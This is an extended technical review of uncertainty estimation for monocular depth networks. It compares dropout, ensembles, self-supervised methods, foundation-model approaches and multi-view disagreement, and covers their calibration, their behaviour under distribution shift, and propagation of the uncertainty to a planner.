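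The advantage was smaller on NYU. At a rate of 0.3, encoder dropout had the lower AUSE, but at 0.5 the two placements tied. Dropout in both halves gave less accurate depths than dropout in either half alone, which the researchers attributed to excessive regularisation. At the higher rate, the network also lost object boundaries, and its data uncertainty became diffuse. The study trained each configuration only once, so differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance.

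### Good ranking, poor calibration

The SceneNet results for AUCE, the average gap between stated and actual interval coverage, are very different from those for AUSE. Every method's AUCE was between 0.48 and 0.50, close to the worst possible score of 0.5, and the researchers report from their calibration curves that all the models were overconfident.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the problem. If errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation is k times the stated one, then

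AUCE = 1/2 − (2/π) · arctan(1/k)

The ensemble's 0.482 on SceneNet corresponds to a k of about 36, so its 90% intervals would contain the true depth less than 4% of the time. Its 0.130 on NYU corresponds to a k of about 1.5, and its 90% intervals would contain the true depth 72% of the time. These figures are approximate because real errors are not exactly Gaussian, but the difference between the datasets is too large for that to explain.

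The study does not explain the difference either. Its formula counts only half of the Laplace data variance, but this makes the standard deviations too small by a factor of 1.4 at most, which could explain part of the shortfall on NYU but almost none of the shortfall on SceneNet. It is also puzzling that including model uncertainty for decoder dropout on SceneNet worsened calibration compared with a single run, since adding variance should help when intervals are too narrow.

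The paper's introduction calls the estimates "reasonably well calibrated", but its conclusion lists overconfidence as a problem for future work. The SceneNet numbers are more consistent with overconfidence. The uncertainties could still identify the least reliable pixels, and the researchers used them this way when aligning point clouds.

The ensemble's lead in calibration is also slight. Its AUCE on SceneNet is 0.482, against 0.483 for encoder dropout at the higher rate, and decoder dropout did marginally better than the ensemble on NYU. This benchmark therefore supports ensembles mainly for ranking.

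### Memory, time and training

A single dropout network needed 56 MB of memory, while an ensemble of 18 networks needed about 1 GB and 18 training runs. Dropout is no faster per sample, because both methods require a full pass through a network for each sample. On a powerful desktop graphics card, a pass took 3 to 4 milliseconds, so 18 passes in sequence take about 54 to 72 milliseconds.

More samples improved the results, but the gains were small beyond 18 samples on SceneNet. On NYU, the gains flattened after about 18 networks for the ensemble and 32 passes for dropout. An engineer can therefore use far fewer than 64 passes.

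Sampling is less practical with larger networks because each pass takes longer. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* reports timings for Monodepth2, a small convolutional successor to MonoDepth, and MonoViT, a transformer. One pass took 5.9 milliseconds with Monodepth2 and 29 with MonoViT. Eight passes took 47 milliseconds with Monodepth2 and 234 with MonoViT. A car at 20 m/s travels 4.7 m in 234 milliseconds.

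Several methods need less computation. A sub-ensemble shares most of the network and duplicates only the final part that outputs depth. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) includes it among the more efficient methods it compares for large depth models. The gradient-based method needs no retraining. It predicts depth for an image and for its mirror image, flips the second map back, and computes how strongly the difference between the maps depends on the features inside the decoder. Large gradients mark uncertain pixels. This took 19 milliseconds with Monodepth2, less than half the time of eight passes. However, the method rescales its scores to between 0 and 1, so they rank pixels by uncertainty but don't give an error in metres.

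### Why photometric error is a poor substitute

Poggi and colleagues compared eleven ways of estimating uncertainty in depth networks trained without measured depths. They trained Monodepth2 on KITTI using video alone, stereo pairs alone, or both.

The simplest method measures uncertainty as the difference between the depths predicted for an image and for its mirror image. Three others use the variance of several predictions, which come from dropout, an ensemble, or snapshots saved during one training run. Another adds an output that predicts the photometric error, the difference between the rebuilt view and the real one. The rest are photometric likelihood and self-teaching, both described below, and the four combinations that pair one of these with ensembles or snapshots. All the sampling methods used eight samples.

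Photometric likelihood adapts the Laplace loss to self-supervision. There is no measured depth y, so the photometric error E takes the place of |y − μ|:

Loss = E / u + log u

The network learns to predict a large u where the reconstruction is likely to be poor. But u describes errors in brightness and colour, which are only indirectly related to errors in depth. On a blank wall, the reconstruction still looks right when the depth is wrong, because the colour comes from another part of the same wall. On a shiny car, even the correct depth can give a poor match because reflections change with the viewpoint.

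Video adds a further problem because a second network must estimate how the camera moved. If a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels moves half a metre sideways, a point 40 m away should shift by 9 pixels. If the network's rotation estimate is wrong by 0.1 degrees, it adds about 1.3 pixels to every predicted shift near the centre of the image. The images then match perfectly at a depth of 46.5 m instead of the correct 40 m. The photometric error and u therefore both mix errors in depth with errors in motion. With a stereo pair, the distance and angle between the cameras are known, so depth is the only unknown in the geometry.

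Self-teaching, which Poggi and colleagues introduced, removes motion from the uncertainty loss. They first train a network in the usual self-supervised way. This teacher then predicts a depth map for every training image, and a second network of the same design, the student, learns from these maps as if they were measurements:

Loss = |μ − t| / σ + log σ

Here t is the teacher's depth, and μ and σ are the student's depth and error scale. The loss now compares one depth with another. The student learns a large σ where the teacher gives inconsistent depths to pixels that look alike. This method requires two training runs, but only one forward pass per image at inference. If the teacher makes a consistent mistake, it looks like a reliable label, so the student can learn both the wrong depth and a small σ.

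### Results with video and with stereo

In the table, AUSE and AURG use relative error. AURG is the improvement over removing pixels at random, so zero means no better than chance. Without any uncertainty estimate, Monodepth2 had a relative error of 0.090 with video training and 0.085 with stereo.

| Method | Trainings | Passes | Video: relative error | Video: AUSE | Video: AURG | Stereo: relative error | Stereo: AUSE | Stereo: AURG |
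|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 1 | 2 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Dropout | 1 | 8 | 0.101 | 0.065 | 0.000 | 0.129 | 0.103 | −0.029 |
| Ensemble | 8 | 8 | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Photometric likelihood | 1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| Self-teaching | 2 | 1 | 0.087 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.084 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
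| Ensemble and photometric likelihood | 8 | 8 | 0.092 | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Ensemble and self-teaching | 9 | 8 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.035 |

When networks were trained on video, the disagreement among eight of them was no better than chance at identifying pixels with a high relative error, and worse than chance when judged by root-mean-square error. Comparing one network's predictions for an image and its mirror image did better and took only two passes. Combining an ensemble with self-teaching worked best, but self-teaching alone did almost as well with two training runs instead of nine and one pass instead of eight.

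Poggi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the unknown scale in video training. Each member of the ensemble can learn a different scale, so the members' depths can differ even where they predict the same shape. Evaluators rescale the depth map before measuring its errors, so this disagreement doesn't help find them. The stereo results support this explanation, since the same ensemble did much better once the training images fixed the scale, but they don't prove it, because stereo training also removes the errors in estimated motion. Rescaling each member's depths before comparing them would separate the two causes.

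Stereo training also made photometric likelihood competitive with self-teaching. The two tied on relative error, and photometric likelihood did better on root-mean-square error. Dropout raised the relative error of the depths by half, and discarding the pixels it marked as uncertain left a less accurate set than discarding pixels at random.

Poggi and colleagues found much the same patterns when they changed the scoring, either by ignoring everything beyond 50 m or by using raw laser measurements instead of a cleaned-up version. With the raw measurements, the video-trained ensemble's AURG rose slightly above chance, to 0.010, but self-teaching reached 0.038.

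### One pass with MonoProb

MonoProb, which Marsal and colleagues built on Monodepth2, uses depth uncertainty when it reconstructs images during training. For each pixel, the network outputs a mean depth μ and a fraction α between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation is σ = αμ. MonoProb then takes nine depths per pixel, consisting of the mean and four on each side, at 0.67, 1.01, 1.35 and 1.79 standard deviations. For a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, the nine depths range from 16.4 to 23.6 m. MonoProb rebuilds the image once for each depth, averages the nine versions with more weight on those from depths near the mean, and compares the average with the real image.

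This pushes the network towards a sensible spread. A wider spread lets some of the nine depths pick up the right colour when the mean depth is wrong, but only blurs the reconstruction when the mean is right. Blank surfaces are again the exception, since all nine depths give the same colour and the loss hardly constrains the spread. The fraction α was essential. When the network output σ directly, training failed and the relative error rose from 0.089 to 0.418.

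The network needs the nine depths only during training. After that, one pass gives the depth and its standard deviation. With video training, this version had an AUSE of 0.031, about the same as self-teaching, and it needed one training run instead of two. When AUSE was computed with root-mean-square error, this version did much better, at 0.72 against 2.01 for self-teaching.

Marsal and colleagues then added a student trained to match the teacher's whole distribution by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. This lowered the AUSE to 0.022 with video and from 0.023 to 0.018 with stereo, better than any of the eleven strategies. A student trained only on the teacher's mean depths did nearly as well, so copying the whole distribution added little to the gain from training a student on this teacher.

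MonoProb's uncertainty estimates also ranked errors well but were too small. In Kim and Huang's tests, described earlier, its typical error was nearly twice what its standard deviation implied.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about dropout

Dropout came close to the ensemble in one benchmark and failed in the other. The studies differ most obviously in their training signal, but also in several other ways that affect the comparison.

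One difference between the studies is what they counted as uncertainty. In their supervised benchmark, Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues added the learned error scale to the spread between dropout runs. Poggi and colleagues scored dropout on the spread alone, and combined the two measures only for ensembles and snapshots. Much of dropout's success in the supervised benchmark may therefore come from the error scale.

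*Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* supports the same conclusion in a later test on NYU, which trained Monodepth2 on measured depths and scored each source of uncertainty separately. The error scale from one network in one pass had an AUSE of 0.056 by relative error, against 0.057 for the disagreement among eight networks and 0.086 for decoder dropout. On familiar scenes, a network that also outputs an error scale can therefore rank errors as well as an ensemble, with an eighth of the computation at run time. The case for using more computation depends on unfamiliar scenes, where a learned error scale has no particular reason to stay accurate.

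The comparison also depends on the error measure. In that NYU test, decoder dropout was close to chance by relative error, with an AURG of 0.002 against 0.026 for the ensemble, but by root-mean-square error the two were almost level, at 0.160 and 0.168. With video training on KITTI, dropout did no better than chance by relative error but clearly beat it by root-mean-square error. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues computed AUSE only from root-mean-square error, which favours dropout.

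Dropout placement is another possible explanation. Poggi and colleagues used dropout only in the decoder, the position that did worse on SceneNet. Neither benchmark included encoder dropout with self-supervised training, so it is unclear whether this would have prevented the failure. Poggi and colleagues also built their ensembles differently, training each member on a random quarter of the training images, which makes the members more varied but probably weaker.

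Dropout does not fail with stereo training on every architecture. When the 2025 study repeated the test with MonoViT, decoder dropout beat chance, with an AURG of 0.020 against 0.015 for the ensemble. The ensemble trained on video was again no better than chance, so its poor result has now held on two architectures.

### Are dropout and ensembles Bayesian at all?

Researchers use both methods to approximate the posterior over the network's weights. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) argues that dropout does not approximate it. Under dropout, each weight can only keep its trained value or become zero. The method determines these combinations, and they carry no information about which other weights would fit the data. The resulting distribution has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one.

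Le Folgoc and colleagues tested dropout on a curve-fitting model with only ten weights, small enough to compute the exact posterior. Dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the curve. None of them matched the true curve, so dropout gave the correct weights zero probability, whereas every Gaussian approximation gave them a positive density. They conclude that dropout in effect changes the model instead of approximating the original model's posterior.

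The zero probability is a less serious problem for depth than it sounds. Any finite set of networks, including an ensemble, has the same property, and a depth network with an error scale still spreads probability over all depths around each prediction. A more serious objection is that the spread between dropout runs need not match the uncertainty that remains after training on the data.

The objection to ensembles is that their members sit at peaks of the posterior and do not account for how much probability surrounds each peak. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues accept this and call ensembles "not truly a Bayesian approach". Even an infinite ensemble would not converge to the posterior.

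Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, defend ensembles on the grounds that the purpose of the posterior is to supply a weighted average of predictions. A second setting of the network's weights adds little to that average if it predicts the same depths as the first. A few networks from different peaks of the posterior can therefore approximate the average better than many samples from around one peak.

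They tested this on a small regression problem for which they could compute the Bayesian prediction almost exactly. An ensemble of fifty independently trained networks came close to that prediction, including in the gaps between clusters of data. Variational inference with independent weights was extremely overconfident in those gaps, and drawing more samples from it made almost no difference.

Other papers argue that deep ensembles are themselves Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats them as approximate inference that replaces the posterior with a set of points at its local peaks. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that they average over an exact posterior, provided that the prior is learned from the data. These arguments show which assumptions would make an ensemble Bayesian, but classifying it that way does not make its 90% intervals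 contain the true depth more often.

Ensembles also have an advantage that doesn't depend on a Bayesian argument. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), on forecasting El Niño, points out that for the usual convex losses, the loss of the averaged prediction never exceeds the average loss of the members. If two networks predict 18 and 24 m for a surface at 20 m, their squared errors are 4 and 16 m², which average 10 m². Their mean prediction, 21 m, has a squared error of only 1 m². This guarantee applies to the averaged prediction but not to the disagreement between members, which is why video-trained ensembles can give reasonable depths and useless uncertainties.

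Closer approximations to the posterior have not brought clear gains so far. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. On data like the training data, the ordinary ensembles did as well or better once they were large enough. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a great deal of computation but approaches the true posterior as it runs longer. The resulting predictions differed from those of ensembles and were surprisingly poor when the test data differed from the training data.

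## Do the estimates hold in unfamiliar scenes and in large pretrained models?

An uncertainty estimate matters most when an image differs from the training images, because depth errors are larger there. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, measured this increase for two networks trained on KITTI. On virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated driving scenes, the relative error of Monodepth2 rose from 0.090 to 0.305 and that of MonoViT from 0.079 to 0.257. The uncertainty estimate comes from the same weights and training images as the depth, so both are extrapolations on an unfamiliar image, and the training loss does not ensure that the uncertainty rises with the depth error.

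Weather, blur, a new camera or a new kind of scene can cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training images and the images a network is used on. Robustness tests usually measure how much depth accuracy falls. *RoboDepth* (2023) covers darkness, frost, low contrast and several kinds of blur, and *Structure-Centric Robust Monocular Depth Estimation via Knowledge Distillation* (2024) takes networks trained on clear KITTI images and tests them in artificial snow and in real rain and fog. The uncertainty needs to be tested separately, because a network that loses accuracy in fog can still be safe if its uncertainty rises to match.

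### Does uncertainty rise on unfamiliar images?

Hornauer and colleagues averaged each network's uncertainty over each image's pixels and tested whether this average separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a random unfamiliar image has a higher average than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50.

| Network and training set | Unfamiliar images | Learned error scale | Dropout | Mirror image | Reconstruction |
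|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, NYU | Outdoor photographs | 77 | 50 | 56 | 75 |
| Pixelformer, NYU | Outdoor photographs | 41 | 88 | 79 | 93 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Rooms | 34 | 25 | 97 | 99 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Indian roads | 41 | 53 | 60 | 89 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Virtual KITTI | 26 | 37 | 76 | 99 |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Rooms | 23 | 69 | 94 | over 99 |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Indian roads | 35 | 64 | 47 | 96 |
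| MonoViT, KITTI | Virtual KITTI | 25 | 51 | 68 | 97 |

Many of the scores are below 50, so the network was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images. On KITTI, this holds for the learned error scale in all six tests. Those networks trained on video, so their scale predicts photometric error, which stays low on smooth surfaces even when the depth is wrong. Rooms and computer graphics may contain more smooth surfaces than German streets. An engineer could reverse a score that is reliably below 50, but the direction changes between networks. With NYU training, the learned scale detected outdoor photographs fairly well in Monodepth2 but did worse than chance in Pixelformer, a transformer, while dropout did the opposite.

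The last column shows results for the detector that Hornauer and colleagues propose. They freeze the depth network's encoder and train a second decoder to rebuild the input photograph from the encoder's features, using only familiar images. On unfamiliar images this decoder gets the outlines right but the colours wrong, so the average colour error serves as the alarm. With the threshold set to let 95% of KITTI images pass, the detector for MonoViT misses 15% of the Indian images, while dropout misses 83%. The frozen encoder is essential, because an encoder and decoder trained together from scratch to copy images copied unfamiliar ones just as well and detected almost nothing.

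However, a method can do well on this test by recognising the dataset, without predicting errors. Van Dijk and de Croon found that converting KITTI images to greyscale hardly affected MonoDepth's accuracy, so a method that flags unusual colours might reject images whose depth estimates are fine. It might also miss an unfamiliar object that covers a small part of a familiar road. Flagging an image also doesn't identify the cause of an error. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026) makes this point about uncertainty estimates in general, which predict where a model is likely to be wrong but not why.

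### Ensembles under a moderate and an extreme shift

Hornauer and colleagues did not test ensembles, but Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) did in *UfM*. They trained versions of Monodepth2 on measured depths from NYU and tested them on 100 video sequences from ScanNet, another collection of indoor scenes. The shift from NYU to ScanNet is moderate, and 67 to 70% of predicted depths were within 25% of the true ones.

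The table gives three scores, and lower is better for each. The negative log-likelihood is the Gaussian loss from earlier plus a constant, and it heavily penalises confident mistakes. The band error compares the probability that each network assigned to the true depth being within 25% of its prediction with how often this happened. The quantile error compares the level of each predicted quantile with the share of true depths below that quantile.

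| Source of uncertainty | Negative log-likelihood | Band error | Quantile error | Added energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance, one network | 4.10 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 10 mJ |
| Evidential regression | 3.51 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 30 mJ |
| Decoder dropout, 10 runs | 3.87 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1,854 mJ |
| Ensemble of 10 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1,857 mJ |

Each of the ten ensemble members also has a learned variance, so the difference between the first and last rows shows what the disagreement between members adds. On familiar scenes, a learned error scale ranked errors as well as an ensemble. On unfamiliar scenes, the ensemble made far fewer confident mistakes, although its quantile error was hardly better. Dropout used as much energy as the ensemble and added almost nothing.

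The ensemble's advantage disappears under a larger shift. Sudhakar and colleagues also ran the indoor networks on forests and cities from the TartanAir dataset and on driving sequences from KITTI-360. Almost none of the predicted depths were within 25% of the truth, yet the ensemble's uncertainty remained low. All ten members had been trained on rooms, and they agreed on depths that were much too small. The range of their predictions limits how much they can disagree. If ten networks place a building between 5 and 6 m away, the standard deviation is at most 0.5 m, even if the building is really 60 m away and the error is more than a hundred times larger. Kendall and Gal's earlier results had suggested this problem, since the model variance of their outdoor network rose by only 75% on images of rooms.

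Rescaling the uncertainty using familiar images offers limited protection in unfamiliar scenes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, cites work by Ovadia and colleagues in which temperature scaling, a one-constant correction for classifiers, frequently failed under even moderate shift in the data. *Density-Regression* (2024) instead builds the distance from the training data into the network, and its depth uncertainty rose on noisy images and on outdoor driving scenes from ApolloScape. Uncertainty should rise on such images, but the rise alone does not show that it is large enough.

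### Five methods on a large pretrained model

Large pretrained models, also called foundation models, reduce the problem of unfamiliar scenes by training on millions of varied photographs, but their uncertainty is harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues call ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout impractical for models this large, and the training data is so broad that it is unclear which scenes count as unfamiliar.

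Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth*, looked for methods that would still work. They took Depth Anything V2, which had learned relative depth from synthetic images and from real photographs labelled by a larger model, and fine-tuned it to predict metres. The journal version, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2026), reports results for three encoder sizes and five methods:

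- A Gaussian likelihood needs one extra output, the variance, and replaces the usual loss with the Gaussian loss.
- Learned confidence adds an output like the confidence of DA3 and VGGT and trains it with the same kind of loss.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off 10% of the units and runs the model ten times.
- A sub-ensemble has ten output heads with different random starting weights on one shared encoder. Each training batch updates one head, chosen at random.
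- Test-time augmentation compares the depths predicted for the image, its mirror image and an upside-down copy.

Landgraf and colleagues left out full deep ensembles because starting each member from random weights would discard the pretraining. Every member could instead start from the pretrained weights, but in de Jong and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, ensembles built this way almost completely failed to separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty.

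They fine-tuned and tested the model separately on four datasets. This version of NYU has 795 training images of rooms, Cityscapes has 2,975 of streets, and UseGeo has 551 aerial photographs. HOPE shows household objects and is the only dataset with a deliberate shift between training and test images, since its 49,450 training images are synthetic and its 457 test images are real. Endoscopy has the same problem when networks are trained on synthetic colons. The table shows results for the largest encoder, which has 335 million weights. AUSE values are comparable only within a dataset.

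| Method | Time per image | NYU: relative error | NYU: AUSE | Cityscapes: relative error | Cityscapes: AUSE | UseGeo: relative error | UseGeo: AUSE | HOPE: relative error | HOPE: AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 57 ms | 0.068 | – | 0.256 | – | 0.065 | – | 0.238 | – |
| Gaussian likelihood | 57 ms | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.234 | 2.93 | 0.073 | 2.90 | 0.244 | 0.124 |
| Learned confidence | 57 ms | 0.069 | 0.133 | 0.280 | 9.63 | 0.056 | 2.24 | 0.226 | 0.536 |
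| Dropout | 570 ms | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.272 | 3.26 | 0.071 | 2.36 | 0.272 | 0.192 |
| Sub-ensemble | 132 ms | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.272 | 2.62 | 0.067 | 2.53 | 0.252 | 0.187 |
| Test-time augmentation | 173 ms | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.227 | 4.70 | 0.063 | 2.42 | 0.232 | 0.174 |

(All the accuracy figures for dropout on NYU are identical for the medium and the large encoder, which suggests a copying error in the paper.)

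Landgraf and colleagues recommend the Gaussian likelihood. It had the lowest AUSE on NYU and HOPE with every encoder, changed depth accuracy only slightly on those two datasets, and took no measurable extra time. This setting favours the method because fine-tuning uses measured depths, so the variance output is trained on real errors in metres. The method also keeps the pretrained features and runs the model only once. On three of the four datasets, the test images resemble the fine-tuning images, so the learned variance should be valid there.

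The results vary more than the recommendation suggests. The paper describes the Gaussian likelihood as decisively best on Cityscapes, but its figures support this only for the smallest encoder. With the two larger encoders, the sub-ensemble had a lower AUSE than the Gaussian method, and both the sub-ensemble and dropout had higher rank correlations between uncertainty and error. The Gaussian method's correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.53 as the encoder grew. No method worked well on the aerial images, where correlations were between −0.04 and 0.13. Landgraf and colleagues attribute the Gaussian method's poor result there to the large distances, which inflate a loss computed in metres, and suggest normalising the depths first.

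The scoring may also favour the Gaussian likelihood. The rank correlation uses errors in metres, which is what the Gaussian loss trains on, while learned confidence trains on errors in the logarithm of depth and so should follow relative error more closely. This could explain part of its bad showing. There are signs of the same mismatch in another of the study's scores, which counts a pixel as certain if its uncertainty is below the median for the image. On HOPE, with the Gaussian likelihood and the large encoder, only 46% of the certain pixels had a depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, although 59% of all pixels did. Nearby pixels tend to have small uncertainties in metres, but a small error there can be a large fraction of the distance. (The paper may also average the two figures differently.)

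None of these scores shows whether the variances are the right size, and the study does not report how often intervals contain the true depth. The variances would still need a calibration test before a planner used them to compute a braking distance.

### Can data uncertainty flag an unfamiliar scene?

A Gaussian likelihood with fixed weights captures only data uncertainty, so in theory it cannot represent ignorance about a new kind of scene. But its variance depends on the image, so it can rise on an unfamiliar image that shares features with difficult training images, such as blur or great distance. That may be why the Gaussian likelihood still ranked errors best on HOPE, where real photographs replaced synthetic ones but the task and the type of object stayed the same.

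The other experiments show that this is unreliable. The learned error scale detected outdoor photographs in one NYU network but not in the other, and on ScanNet a learned variance without an ensemble produced many confident mistakes. HOPE is also a narrower test than detection, because a network can rank the pixels within an image without giving the whole image a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. A Gaussian likelihood is therefore a sensible default for a large model in the conditions it was fine-tuned for, but a system that may meet other conditions needs a separate check.

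Tests of that kind on large models are still rare. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) compares four methods on a model that labels each pixel with an object class, and includes two out-of-domain settings. Landgraf and colleagues found trade-offs between accuracy, reliability and computational efficiency, and called for methods that improve all three together.

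### Copying an ensemble into one network

Distillation moves the sampling into training, so the final network needs only one pass per image. In *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues train a teacher network with dropout. They run it five times on every training image and add random noise to each prediction according to the teacher's data uncertainty. They then use the Laplace loss to train a student network without dropout to output a mean and a variance that fit these samples. The student also learns from the measured depths.

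The student would underestimate the uncertainty if it were trained on the same images as the teacher, because a network's predictions vary less between dropout runs on images it was trained on. Shen and colleagues therefore change the brightness, contrast and colours of the student's images, so that the teacher's predictions vary about as much as they would on new images.

On NYU the student took 16 milliseconds per image, 46 times faster than fifty runs of the teacher, which took 739. Its uncertainty estimates ranked errors about as well as the teacher's and were slightly better calibrated. On KITTI its calibration error was less than half the teacher's (0.022 against 0.045). With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the student's calibration error on NYU was 0.056 instead of 0.051, probably because five samples describe a distribution poorly. Landgraf (2025) had more success with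 an ensemble teacher in *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*. The student, EMUFormer, predicts depth and object classes together, and its uncertainties on Cityscapes and NYU were at least comparable to the ensemble's with about a tenth of the computation.

A student predicts how much its teacher's outputs would vary. On an unfamiliar image the teacher's runs might spread apart, but the student has to extrapolate that spread from training images, just as a learned variance extrapolates the error. Shen and colleagues tested a shift only for segmentation, from one set of street scenes to another. The student performed better than its teacher, although both did badly. Whether this is also true for depth is an open question.

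### What gradients measure

The gradient-based score in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* suits large models because it works on an already trained network. It is also more informative than the mirror-image difference it is computed from. For Monodepth2 trained on KITTI video, the AUSE by root-mean-square error was 0.53 for the gradient score, 2.87 for the mirror-image difference and 3.99 for an ensemble of eight. The score also improves the uncertainty estimates of networks that already predict their own error. For the self-taught network of Poggi and colleagues, it reduced this AUSE from 2.01 to 0.49.

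Those results come from scenes like the training scenes. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 limits the method's use elsewhere, because the least certain pixel in each image always gets 1, however familiar the scene is. The score can show which parts of an image to trust less, but not whether the whole image is unfamiliar.

### Disagreement between successive views

A moving robot sees the same surfaces repeatedly. If the scene is still and the camera's motion is known, correct depths from different frames place each point on a surface at the same position in space, so a mismatch means at least one depth is wrong. Sudhakar and colleagues' method, UfM* (Uncertainty from Motion*), measures this mismatch while running the depth network only once per frame.

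The program groups the predicted depths into a small number of three-dimensional Gaussians, ellipsoids that each cover a patch of surface. It then uses the camera's motion to move the Gaussians stored from earlier frames into the current view, and pairs old and new ones that overlap in the image. It doesn't pair them by position in space because that would match only the patches that already agree. For each pair, the program computes the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the squared distance between the two centres plus a term for any difference in shape. It uses a running average of this value as the disagreement for that patch and adds it to the network's learned variance.

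Suppose a chair first appears at 2.0 m and then, in the next frame, at 2.4 m after correction for the camera's motion. If the two patches have the same shape, the squared distance between them is 0.16 m². If they also have equal weight, the running average rises from 0 to 0.08 m². Adding this to a learned variance of 0.04 m² raises the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.35 m.

On the 100 ScanNet sequences, a single network with a learned variance and UfM* had a band error of 0.13, 24% lower than the 0.17 of the ensemble of ten, and a quantile error of 0.13, 28% lower than the ensemble's 0.18. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly for the band error but not for the quantile error. Most of the gain came from patches where the ensemble had assigned low uncertainty to wrong depths, but the single network also assigned unnecessarily high uncertainty to some correct depths.

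UfM* used 61 mJ per image to estimate uncertainty, about 3% of the ensemble's 1,857 mJ. It needed about 0.02% of the ensemble's 1,245 MB of additional memory. These figures exclude the depth network. With it included, the system needs about a tenth of the ensemble's energy and memory. UfM* saves memory by using Gaussians, fewer than 700 of which described one entire room. An earlier version, UfM, stored every point separately and needed about 75 MB. On a miniature car, UfM* processed 30 frames per second on two cores of a small processor.

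UfM* also works on a pretrained model without retraining. With Depth Anything V2 and no other source of uncertainty, the band error on ScanNet was 0.14 and the quantile error was 0.17, compared with 0.23 and 0.26 for the earlier UfM. UfM* is one of the few methods whose calibration has been measured for a large model on data the model was not fine-tuned for, though some sequences remained poorly calibrated.

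The method mainly needs a second, different view. A patch that has appeared in only one frame gives no disagreement to measure, so the method adds nothing for a pedestrian who has just stepped into sight. With a still camera, a deterministic network keeps receiving nearly the same image and repeats the same error. Alternating between ensemble members from frame to frame, which UfM* also allows, would still reveal differences between the members. When Sudhakar and colleagues skipped frames so that successive views overlapped less, the benefit shrank towards zero.

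Moving objects cause the opposite problem. A car approaching at 10 m/s moves 0.33 m between frames at 30 frames per second, and the program counts this as disagreement even if both depths are correct. Errors in the camera's estimated motion have a similar effect. The ScanNet motion estimates come from BundleFusion, which uses a depth sensor, so a robot with a single ordinary camera would usually have less accurate estimates. Performance declined gradually when the researchers added artificial noise to the motion estimates.

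An error that repeats in every view is harder to catch. Suppose a network always doubles the distance, and a car drives at 20 m/s towards a wall 20 m away. The network first puts the wall at 40 m. One frame later the car has moved 0.67 m, so the stored prediction implies 39.33 m, while the new one is 38.67 m. The two differ by only 0.67 m, although the error is almost 20 m. In the outdoor tests, where the indoor networks were wrong by tens of metres or more, the ensemble was overconfident both with and without UfM*.

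## How is depth uncertainty carried through to an action?

A depth network outputs a distance and an error scale for each pixel, but a planner needs to know where obstacles are in space. Software between the two converts the pixels to points, combines the points with other measurements and estimates the risk of each possible motion. Each step relies on assumptions about the errors, and a wrong assumption can do more harm than the errors themselves.

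### From a pixel to a point in space

Let a pixel lie u pixels to the right of the image centre and v pixels below it. With focal length f and depth Z, the surface at that pixel has the coordinates

(X, Y, Z) = (u · Z / f, v · Z / f, Z)

All three coordinates are proportional to Z, so a depth error moves the point along the line of sight. At a focal length of 720 pixels, a pixel 216 pixels to the right of the centre with a depth of 50 m shows a point 15 m to the side. If the standard deviation of the depth is 5 m, that of the sideways position is 1.5 m. The two errors always occur together, so if the true depth is 55 m, the point is 16.5 m to the side.

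A covariance matrix records this link. It holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. If r is the vector (u/f, v/f, 1) and σ is the standard deviation of the depth, the matrix is σ² r rᵀ. *Variational Monocular Depth Estimation for Reliability Prediction* (2020) also includes errors in the pixel's position in the image, which are usually small. One pixel at 50 m corresponds to 7 cm. The likely positions of the point therefore form a needle pointing at the camera, several metres long and a few centimetres wide. Software that replaced the needle with a ball of the same diameter as the needle's length would treat a car straight ahead as a possible obstacle in the neighbouring lanes.

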